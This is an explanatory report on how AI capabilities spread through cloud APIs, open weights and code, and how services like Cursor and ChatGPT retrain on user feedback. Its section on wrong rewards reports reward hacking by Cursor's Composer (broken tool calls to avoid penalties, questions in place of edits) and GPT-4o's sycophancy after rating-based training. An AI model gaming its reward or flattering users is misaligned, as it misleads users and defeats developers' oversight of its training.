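# How AI capabilities spread through cloud services and open-source code

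## What spreads, and by which routes

Companies that build large AI models spread the models' capabilities in two main ways. They can rent out a model as a cloud service, running it on their own machines while customers use it over the internet. Or they can publish software, research papers and sometimes the finished model for others to copy and keep. A cloud service also lets the provider collect users' questions, corrections and complaints and train on them.

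A company that later changes its mind can close some of these channels but not others. How developers make a model and what they have when they finish help explain why.

### Making a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine what it does, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights. The model is a convenient example because DeepSeek's engineers described their work at length in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

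Developers start with data, code and compute (the processing power that training takes, measured in arithmetic operations). In the first large stage of training, called pre-training, the code processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. The text came from the public internet and from data providers under contract, according to the technical documentation published with the model (DeepSeek, 2026).

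After pre-training, a model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, shapes how it answers and acts. DeepSeek's engineers built a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and agent work (tasks in which a model takes many steps by itself). They fine-tuned each specialist by training it further on a smaller set of good examples from its field. Then they applied reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a high numerical reward. Finally, they trained one combined model to match the predictions of all the specialists.

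*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including ones that let a model use more computing power while it answers. This affects how capability spreads, because users' data can enter during post-training. DeepSeek states that its research team writes the question-and-answer pairs for this stage, "with a small portion potentially based on user input". An outsider who downloads a model can also take over its development at this stage.

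A developer that has trained a model has its weights, code, know-how and, if it sells access, a running service. The weights are a set of files. At four bits per number, the precision DeepSeek uses for part of the model, 1.6 trillion numbers take up about 800 gigabytes. Higher precision would double or quadruple that, but the files would still fit on a few hard drives. Some of the code is for training a model and some is for running one. The know-how is partly in papers and partly in people's heads. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the coefficients inside its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 for eight iterations, then 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for two more), and a competent reader can copy those in a minute. It is much harder to learn from a paper what the engineers tried and dropped. Nobody can download the running service, which includes computers, staff, customer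 accounts and filters around the model.

### What counts as diffusion

This kind of spread is usually called diffusion. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier defines diffusion for AI as "the spread of artifacts among different actors", where an artifact can be a trained model, code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. His case studies run to late 2022 and concern models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3.

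Cottier sorts cases by how the recipient got the artifact. In open publication, the makers release it or allow someone else to. In replication, someone trains a new model from scratch with the same design and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, someone slightly changes an existing method and gets something as good or better. Cottier also considers cases where two groups had the same idea independently, because they help show how much difference withholding a result would have made. He excludes espionage and leaks by staff because they did not seem to have mattered up to then.

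Read strictly, the definition leaves out most customers, who pay for answers from a hosted model. They acquire no artifact, but they can now do things they could not do before. It therefore makes sense for diffusion to include the ability to use a model as well as possession of one. The table also includes the flow of user data back to the provider, which is not diffusion in either sense but affects who gains an advantage.

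| Route | What moves | Who receives it | Can the sender stop it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an API | Answers, one request at a time; the weights stay on the provider's servers | Customers whom the provider accepts | Yes. The provider can close an account or withdraw the model, though customers keep the answers they already have |
| Open-source code | Software for training or running models, and the methods written into it | Anyone | Not for versions already out. The publisher can only hold back later ones |
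| Open weights | The trained model itself | Anyone with the hardware to run it, though some releases require approval first | No. Existing copies keep working |
| Distillation | Answers in bulk, which serve as training examples for another model | A developer who can get at the stronger model's answers | In part. The provider can block further requests but cannot recall answers or undo the training |
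| User data flowing inward | Prompts, ratings, edits and other traces of use | The company that runs the service | In part. Users can stop sending data, but what a model has already learned from it stays in the weights unless the company retrains |

A customer's software sends requests to a hosted model and receives answers through an API, or application programming interface. If the weights never leave the developer, the model is closed, and the developer can monitor requests, refuse some and cut off users. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers cannot revise their design and training decisions once a model is public, and that they have trouble monitoring it because they have limited ability to trace versions as they spread.

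A model can also lose its safeguards as it spreads, even if the model itself doesn't change. The French company Mistral openly released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in the autumn of 2026, after a preview version. It warned that the protections in its API do not automatically come with the download, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Teams that host the model themselves have to build their own protections.

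Open weights also transfer the most capability at once, because whoever downloads a model avoids the cost of training it. Rethink Priorities estimated the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million (with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million). Running BLOOM, an open model of similar size, for a day in 2022 would have cost roughly $240 and produced 150 million words.

The routes overlap. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, and for a closed model an API is the obvious source of those outputs. Someone who downloads open weights can set up their own cloud service, in which case users' data goes to that host and the original developer may never see it. DeepSeek states that it removes identifying details from any user input it trains on, so that nobody can link the input to a person. This protects privacy, but it presumably also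 means that users who change their minds cannot identify their own input and ask for its removal.

### Open code and open weights in one model

Open-source code is software that anyone may read, run, change and pass on, and it need not include a trained model. An open-weight model has weights that people can download, often without its training data or full training code. People in AI often write "open source" when they mean only that the weights are available. With DeepSeek V4, for example, DeepSeek released both open-source code and model weights.

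DeepSeek distributes V4 through an API, under its terms of service, and through public repositories, where the weights and code carry the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to the model card, as reproduced by the hosting vendor FriendliAI in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, the repository includes code for converting the weights and chatting with the model on one's own machines.

DeepSeek also released MegaMoE, code that speeds up mixture-of-experts models on Nvidia chips. These models, which include V4, have many sub-networks and use only some of them for each token. V4-Pro, for example, activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. When the sub-networks are on different chips, the chips must exchange data, and DeepSeek's method transfers that data while the chips calculate. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the method ran general workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as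 strong alternatives without it. A rival could use MegaMoE with its own mixture-of-experts model instead of V4, and firms that only want a working model can download V4's weights without learning how DeepSeek trained them.

DeepSeek describes V4's training data only by broad category, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from the same data. This is normal for open-weight releases. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable ones for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Mozilla also describes a fuller release, presumably outside that sample, from a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

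### From TensorFlow to open weights

On 9 November 2015, Google released TensorFlow, a library for building and training neural networks, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which let any institution use it for free. Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, explained that the company's previous system had depended so heavily on internal infrastructure that its researchers could hardly share code with outsiders. The release provided the tool for making models, with a finished image-recognition model to follow. A year later, Stone (2016), in *Celebrating TensorFlow’s First Year*, counted more than 480 direct contributors, including students and developers at other large companies.

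Google followed the free TensorFlow library with a paid service within five months. On 23 March 2016, *Machine Learning in the Cloud, with TensorFlow* (Bilac, 2016) announced an early version of Cloud Machine Learning, which let customers train TensorFlow models on Google's machines. Google also sold ready-made models, and *Google takes Cloud Machine Learning service mainstream* (Ibarra, 2016) listed APIs for translation, image recognition and speech. Google was late to this business, and *Google Joins Microsoft, AWS in Machine Learning Fray* (Ramel, 2016) compared the new service with existing ones from Microsoft and Amazon. By the time Google made its service generally available in March 2017, the large cloud companies were all talking about "democratizing" AI, as *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI* (Petersen, 2017) observed. Bilac argued that small jobs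 run fine on a desktop while large ones need a hosted system, so a developer who learned TensorFlow for free was a likely future customer for the paid service.

General-purpose language models made it harder to choose between publishing a model and keeping it private. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version. OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that it published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. It kept the weights of GPT-3 private and opened a private beta of an API on 11 June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over an open release: sales would help pay for research, most firms could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas after an open release "access cannot be adjusted". Commercial and safety reasons both favored the API, so it is hard to tell how much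 each influenced the decision.

Open-weight models of GPT-3's class appeared in 2022. Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3 and began giving researchers the weights on request in May. BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, followed within months. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people then had the resources and skill to run such a model on their own. Meta's later LLaMA models became the best-known open-weight family for a time, and Accel AI's *Exploring the NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists LLaMA first among its examples. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, supported wide availability in its July 2024 report and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them (NTIA 2024).

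Public sharing has since grown greatly. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites more than 5 million AI-related projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. It also cites over two million models on Hugging Face, where developers share weights, though public files are not always open in any meaningful sense. Even Amazon, which had sold hosted machine learning for a decade, unveiled its first open-weight model in December 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a CNBC report. In that article, Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, suggested that open models may steer work towards a company's own cloud services and hardware, though she considered lasting revenue uncertain. Releasing an open model is much the same bargain as releasing the TensorFlow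 library.

### Pace and control

Followers save time and money by starting from other people's weights, code or model outputs. The leading developer can also progress faster by using knowledge that others share, which Rethink Priorities lists among the main effects of diffusion. Cloud services bring their operators money and user data. These effects could reduce the leader's advantage, increase it, or speed everyone up without changing their order.

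The route may also affect who can still control a capability after it starts to spread. OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the groups had held the weights and run them on their own hardware. But in the same document, OpenAI predicted that the capabilities of frontier models (the most capable at a given date) "will eventually proliferate widely". If so, companies and governments may mostly control when a capability spreads, and the value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and how people use the time.

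## How a cloud service turns use into a better model

A provider that trains on its users' questions and reactions gives the retrained model to the same users. The speed of this loop varies a lot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can update one of its models several times a day.

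### From one interaction to new weights

Suppose a programmer asks Composer, Cursor's coding agent, to fix a bug. Composer reads some files, changes a few lines and reports back. The programmer keeps the change, deletes it or writes back to complain. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that code in the editor turns these reactions into signals and sends them to Cursor's servers, which collect billions of tokens from sessions with the same version of the model.

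A provider can train on such a record only if the account's terms and settings allow it, and it may try to remove personal details first. OpenAI runs ChatGPT conversations through its Privacy Filter model before outside contractors read and grade them, according to Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, which relays a report by the news site 404 Media. OpenAI concedes that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. The contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may hint at where the user lives.

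The provider then needs some judgement of how well the model did. Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Implicit feedback comes from ordinary behaviour. Cursor, for example, tracks whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. People produce implicit feedback without trying, so there is far more of it, but it's harder to interpret. A programmer might delete a good edit because the plan changed.

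To use this feedback in reinforcement learning, the company has to convert it into a numerical reward. It can use a fixed rule, as Cursor does in the example below, or train a separate model to predict the feedback and use the prediction as the reward. The separate model can score answers that no user has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes using this second method with Love reactions, which users can leave on a chatbot's messages. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot with a moderate weight on predicted Love reactions and another with a heavy weight, then randomly assigned users to one of these or the original. Compared with the original, users left Love reactions 9.7% more often on messages from the moderate version and 28% more often on messages from the heavy one. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship,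 and the researchers concluded that the signal mainly affected the model's personality.

A company can combine many rewards, but it has to decide how much each one counts. OpenAI's post-training rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

Finally, the company tests the new weights. Cursor runs automatic evaluations and deploys the new version if it finds no significant regressions. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model, which it calls "vibe checks". In addition, it runs A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people on the old one.

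### Cursor's Tab model

Tab is Cursor's autocomplete. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts the next edit, and the editor may show it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a good model must also suggest nothing when the code so far doesn't contain enough information for anyone to guess what comes next.

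One solution is to filter the model's suggestions before showing them. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they built the decision of whether to suggest anything into its reward.

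In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average score per suggestion is above zero only when *p* is more than 25%, because one acceptance offsets exactly three rejections. For example, if users accept 40 out of 100 similar suggestions, the acceptances add 30 points and the rejections subtract 15, for an average of 0.15. If they accept only 10, the average is −0.15, and showing nothing would score higher.

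Cursor chose the 25% threshold. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%, and the assistant would make fewer suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The model never receives *p*. It has to learn from individual acceptances and rejections, and Cursor uses a policy-gradient method for this. The "policy" is the model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The method relies on this formula:

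$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta) \cdot R(s, a)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the action (a particular suggestion, or none), θ stands for the model's weights, and π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability the model gives that action in that state. *R* is the reward and *J* is the average reward. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. To compute it, the service finds the change to the weights that would make each logged action more likely, multiplies that change by the reward the action earned, and averages the results.

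An accepted suggestion therefore pushes the weights towards making it again with a strength of 0.75, and a rejected one pushes them away with a strength of 0.25. Showing nothing gives no push, but it can still become more common. The probabilities of all actions add up to one, so when a bad suggestion becomes less likely, some other action, which can be showing nothing, has to become more likely.

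The formula averages over actions that the current model takes, so logs from an older model can skew the result. Suppose the old model proposed renaming a variable in half of all cases and the updated model does so in a twentieth. Yesterday's logs then contain ten times too many renamings, and they give the right direction for updating the old model rather than the new one. They also contain no user reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes. Cursor has to release the new model to get fresh data, which engineers call "on-policy" data. Users therefore take part in an experiment, because the method needs some randomness in what the model suggests.

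In September 2025, Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Each cycle therefore brought in at least 25 million requests, though not all of them led to a suggestion. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

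If both figures are relative changes on comparable traffic, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers got about as much useful help as before, with fewer interruptions. That is a real improvement, and the one the reward was designed to produce, but it doesn't show that the model got better at predicting difficult edits. Cursor also took these measurements itself and didn't publish the underlying acceptance rate or the size of the test.

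### Longer tasks

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, which it had trained mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

The feedback is less clear than Tab's, because a person may react to a whole series of edits and commands at once. The engineers describe the signal as noisy and need large batches of data. A full cycle takes about five hours, including the evaluations, so the data stays entirely or almost entirely on-policy. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its response time fell by 10.3%.

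These figures also come from Cursor, which gave no margins of error, and those matter more when the changes are this small. At the time, most users responded within an hour of an edit. The engineers expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result.

### When the reward is wrong

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward, or avoids a low one, in a way the designers didn't intend. Two cases at Cursor show how easily it can happen in a running product.

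Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Some calls are malformed and fail. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. On a task where Composer would probably fail, a valid attempt risked a negative reward, while a broken call avoided that risk by removing the example from training. Training therefore made broken calls more common on hard tasks. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

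In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. A risky edit could lose points but a clarifying question could not, so Composer increasingly asked questions instead of writing code. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking less attractive than editing, and the share of sessions with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the formula. In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by taking an action that scored zero. Cursor deliberately gave Tab the same kind of option, which is to show nothing.

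Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who want working code will complain, and each complaint helps the engineers find the fault. Their argument depends, as they state, on the reward capturing what users want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives a small example of a mismatch, in which the version with the heaviest weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them but began to end conversations unnecessarily.

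The best-known failure came from honest user ratings. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

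OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together they had probably weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

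A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer when they read it. Errors in code tend to show up sooner than errors in business advice. A person with a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it's brilliant and discover the truth months later, long after the rating has gone into the training data.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. That was weak evidence, because OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

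OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B test results are good. It didn't promise to stop using ratings, which it still describes as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In comments collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. According to Cnews.cz, contractors now read ChatGPT conversations and describe the weaknesses of its answers so that later versions will be less agreeable.

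### Who may train on what

Companies generally train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and on business customers' data only if the customer agrees. The table lists the settings for personal accounts. Its sources are OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and, for Google, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* and Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, both from September 2026.

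| Company | If the user leaves training on | If the user switches training off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may train on ChatGPT conversations. This is the default on Free, Plus and Pro | It leaves new conversations out, unless the user rates an answer |
| Anthropic | It may train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions on Free, Pro and Max, and keeps them for up to five years | It keeps new chats for 30 days |
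| Google | It may train on Gemini chats. This is the default. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes the history | It keeps each chat for 72 hours to run the service, and may still train on chats that come with feedback |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Codex, its coding tool, has a separate control for training on a user's full coding environment, and the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. Engadget notes that companies can still use chats from before a user opted out.

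Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if the user had switched this on. On 28 August 2025 it announced the current terms and gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second probably says more about the effect, since many people never change a setting. Anthropic leaves deleted conversations out of future training.

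The change did not apply to Anthropic's commercial services, including Claude for Work and the API, even when customers reach the API through Amazon or Google. A programmer who uses Claude Code on a personal Max plan may therefore supply training data, while a colleague doing the same work through the API does not. OpenAI similarly promises, in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, not to train by default on data from its business and education plans or its API, though an organisation can opt in. Engadget's guide covers only Google's consumer service, so a business that uses Gemini would have to check its own contract.

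Terms can also change for a small group whose data is unusually valuable. Through its Daybreak Blue programme, OpenAI gives vetted security researchers access to cyber capabilities that it withholds from the public. Individual members had to turn on extra account protection, which automatically switched off training on their data. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that OpenAI e-mailed these members in late October 2026 to say that, from 29 November, it would train on Daybreak Blue sessions in personal accounts even with the training setting off. OpenAI said it wanted to improve safeguards against cyber misuse. Business accounts were exempt.

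Researchers objected because their sessions can contain customers' code and unfixed flaws. OpenAI then promised a specific way to opt out but didn't explain how it would work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). In the same e-mail, OpenAI told individuals that they would lose access to Daybreak Blue through the API on 20 November. They could keep using it through Codex under the new training terms, or move to a business account that wasn't subject to those terms.

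Storing user data for training also creates a privacy risk. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. Scripps News reported that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains partly on anonymised user data. OpenAI said that its process removes names, contact details and metadata, which should make the images hard to trace to a person. It declined to say whether any of the images showed real people.

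### Slower uses of the same records

A company can learn from its users without using their reactions as rewards. Engineers can read the logs to find where a model fails, write a test for that failure and run it on every later version. OpenAI developed its new sycophancy tests this way. The method is slower, but a test doesn't push the model towards whatever users click on. It also remains useful after the model changes, whereas on-policy data goes stale within hours.

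Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' real coding sessions, so it didn't need customers' code. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, compares these tasks with those in public benchmarks. The typical CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular public benchmark. The instructions are also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. A company can see from its own records that real requests involve larger changes and less explanation than public benchmark tasks.

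To build Composer 2, Cursor took an open-weight model, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The engineers added rewards for communication and coding style, and watched for odd behavior. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. These problems resemble Composer's broken tool calls, but a company that finds them in simulation can correct them before customers see them.

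Composer 2 solved 61.3% of CursorBench tasks, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for the model Composer 2 was built on. The improvement can't be compared directly with the 2.28% rise in kept edits, which measures something else, but it suggests that most of Composer's coding ability came from training on prepared tasks and that live feedback mainly adjusted how it behaved. Cursor continued in this direction with Composer 2.5, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also inserted written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong and trained the model towards the answers it gave with the hints.

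GitHub is the closest comparison to Tab, because it trained a model for the same job by the slower route. It first trained on its own pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and performed worse than a general language model. Pull requests show only the final state of the code, without the order of the edits or the abandoned attempts, and they contain almost no examples of moments when the right action is to do nothing. GitHub therefore recorded volunteers inside the company as they edited code, and found that a small, carefully selected set of recordings worked better than a larger one.

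GitHub then used reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion against written criteria. Customers influenced the process later. After developers complained about too many suggestions, GitHub made the next release offer fewer. It also tested promising versions on a small percentage of real requests, and over one summer it rejected nearly thirty candidates.

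GitHub's results look much like Cursor's. In its May release, GitHub showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and developers accepted them at a 23.2% higher rate. In November it showed 24.5% fewer and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. If GitHub counts acceptance per suggestion shown, the total number of accepted suggestions was flat in May and fell by about 4% in November. The two products had different starting points and each company measured its own results, so the figures don't show which method is better. But GitHub achieved gains of a similar size without updating its model from customers' clicks every two hours.

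## How much user data is worth

GitHub's results don't fit well with the popular theory that AI companies with more users get more data, which improves their models and attracts still more users. If the theory is right, rivals will struggle to catch up with a company that has a popular cloud service, even if their engineers are just as good.

Economists have studied this loop mostly in search engines, where clicks show which results people found useful. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) call it data-enabled learning and work out when it protects a market leader from competitors.

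### When data keeps a leader ahead

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant compete over infinitely many periods. Each firm's product has a standalone value *s*, plus a value *f*(*N*) from what the firm has learned in the *N* periods when it won customers. Customers all choose the better deal, so one firm takes the whole market each period. A firm can sell below cost to win customers and their data.

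The winner is the firm with the higher value of

$$s + (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{j} f(N+j)$$

Here δ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next period relative to this one. The second term is a weighted average of what the firm's learning would be worth now and in every later period if it kept winning.

Suppose the two products have the same standalone value. The incumbent has learned all it can from its data, which adds 10 to the product's value for each customer. The entrant has no data but a better algorithm, so each period of sales would add 3, up to 15 after five periods. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the incumbent's discounted average is 10 and the entrant's is about 11.1. The entrant takes the market because it can afford to sell at a loss until its product is better. If δ is 0.8, the entrant's average is about 8.1 and the incumbent keeps the market.

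If both firms learn equally well and their products are otherwise the same, the one with more data wins, and each sale widens its lead. The popular theory is right in this case, but in other cases a leader with a lot of data can lose to a firm that has more left to learn.

The entrant must also be able to cut prices to win. Hagiu and Wright show that if both products are free, customers choose the one that is better today, and the entrant in the example loses by 10 to 0. Many chatbots have free versions, which may make it harder for a newcomer to win customers with lower prices, though it can still offer higher usage limits or a model that costs more to run.

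All this describes across-user learning, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone. Google Maps works this way, because data from each driver's phone helps it predict traffic for the others. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when a smart thermostat learns when someone gets up. This makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't improve the product for new ones. The same firm wins in the model either way, but it profits less from within-user learning, because customers who think ahead know they'll be harder to win away later and demand a lower price at the start.

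Language-model services can learn both from a single customer's use and across users. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, describes a company using a customised version of ChatGPT Enterprise. The model improves as staff use it, but what it learns doesn't pass into the general model. He asks how easily such a company could move to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business data by default, so business customers' use probably does more to raise switching costs than to improve the general model. Most across-user learning has to come from consumers.

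When a service combines the two, customers have a reason to care what other customers choose. Someone who expects to stay with a product wants the one that will learn from the most users. Hagiu and Wright show that this can happen even when the products are free and anyone may switch, and that an incumbent can keep its position merely because everyone expects it to.

### Diminishing returns

The value of extra data depends on how quickly errors fall as data grows. A common way to describe this is

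$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + a \cdot n^{-b}$$

where *n* is the amount of data, *a* sets the size of the error that data can remove, and the floor is what would remain with unlimited data. Doubling the data multiplies the reducible part by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. If *b* is 0.1, this cuts it by about 7%, and if *b* is 0.5, by about 29%.

To halve the reducible error, a company needs four times as much data when *b* is 0.5 but 1,024 times as much when *b* is 0.1. A leader with ten times its rival's data would have 68% less reducible error if *b* is 0.5 and 21% less if *b* is 0.1. In both cases, a million more examples would improve the leader's model less than the rival's.

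This favours followers for some products. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, point out that a smart thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first producer, now faces strong competitors. But for other products, a small reduction in error can be worth a great deal. A collision-warning system takes far more driving data to go from 90% to 99.99% accuracy than to reach 90%, and it needs the extra accuracy because lives depend on it.

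A product may also need data on thousands of separate things. A search engine that has processed a million searches for the weather gains almost nothing from another, but it may have processed an obscure question only once. The company with the most users has more data on each question, so it can keep an advantage across the whole product even if returns diminish for every question.

### Evidence from search and sales forecasts

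Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested how the amount of user data affects results from Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. They took 5,000 queries from German users in one week of April 2020, 1,000 from each of five popularity groups. Cliqz answered every query with the same algorithm at twelve levels of data, from 0.1% to 100% of its past click counts. Two assistants and more than 500 online workers then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. The raters were not told which search engine or how much data had produced each set of results.

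| Queries, by popularity | Average searches per week in Cliqz's data | Share of traffic | Was quality still rising at 100% of Cliqz's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | No |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | No |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | No |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes |

For the three most popular groups of queries, quality levelled off at about 20% of the data, and the raters found Cliqz's results about as good as Google's. With enough click data, a small company's algorithm could therefore compete with the market leader's. For the rarer queries, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for the rarest queries than for the most popular ones. Since rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, they accounted for the overall difference in quality.

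The way Cliqz simulated having less data may exaggerate how fast quality rises for rare queries. Cliqz multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so at the 50% level a page with ten clicks kept five, but a page with one click lost it. Deleting clicks at random would have let half of the one-click pages keep theirs. Klein and colleagues think their results are conservative for other reasons. They kept the algorithm's settings the same, although in practice Cliqz would also have had less data for choosing them, and scaling the counts down avoided the noise of a smaller sample. The experiment shows that more data on rare queries helps, but not whether Cliqz would have matched Google with all of Google's data.

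A search engine also collects data about the person searching. Suppose two people type "jaguar", and one has been reading about cars and the other about wildlife. If the search engine knows this, it can learn from their clicks which results suit which kind of person. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that more data about individual users made learning across users more efficient at Yahoo.

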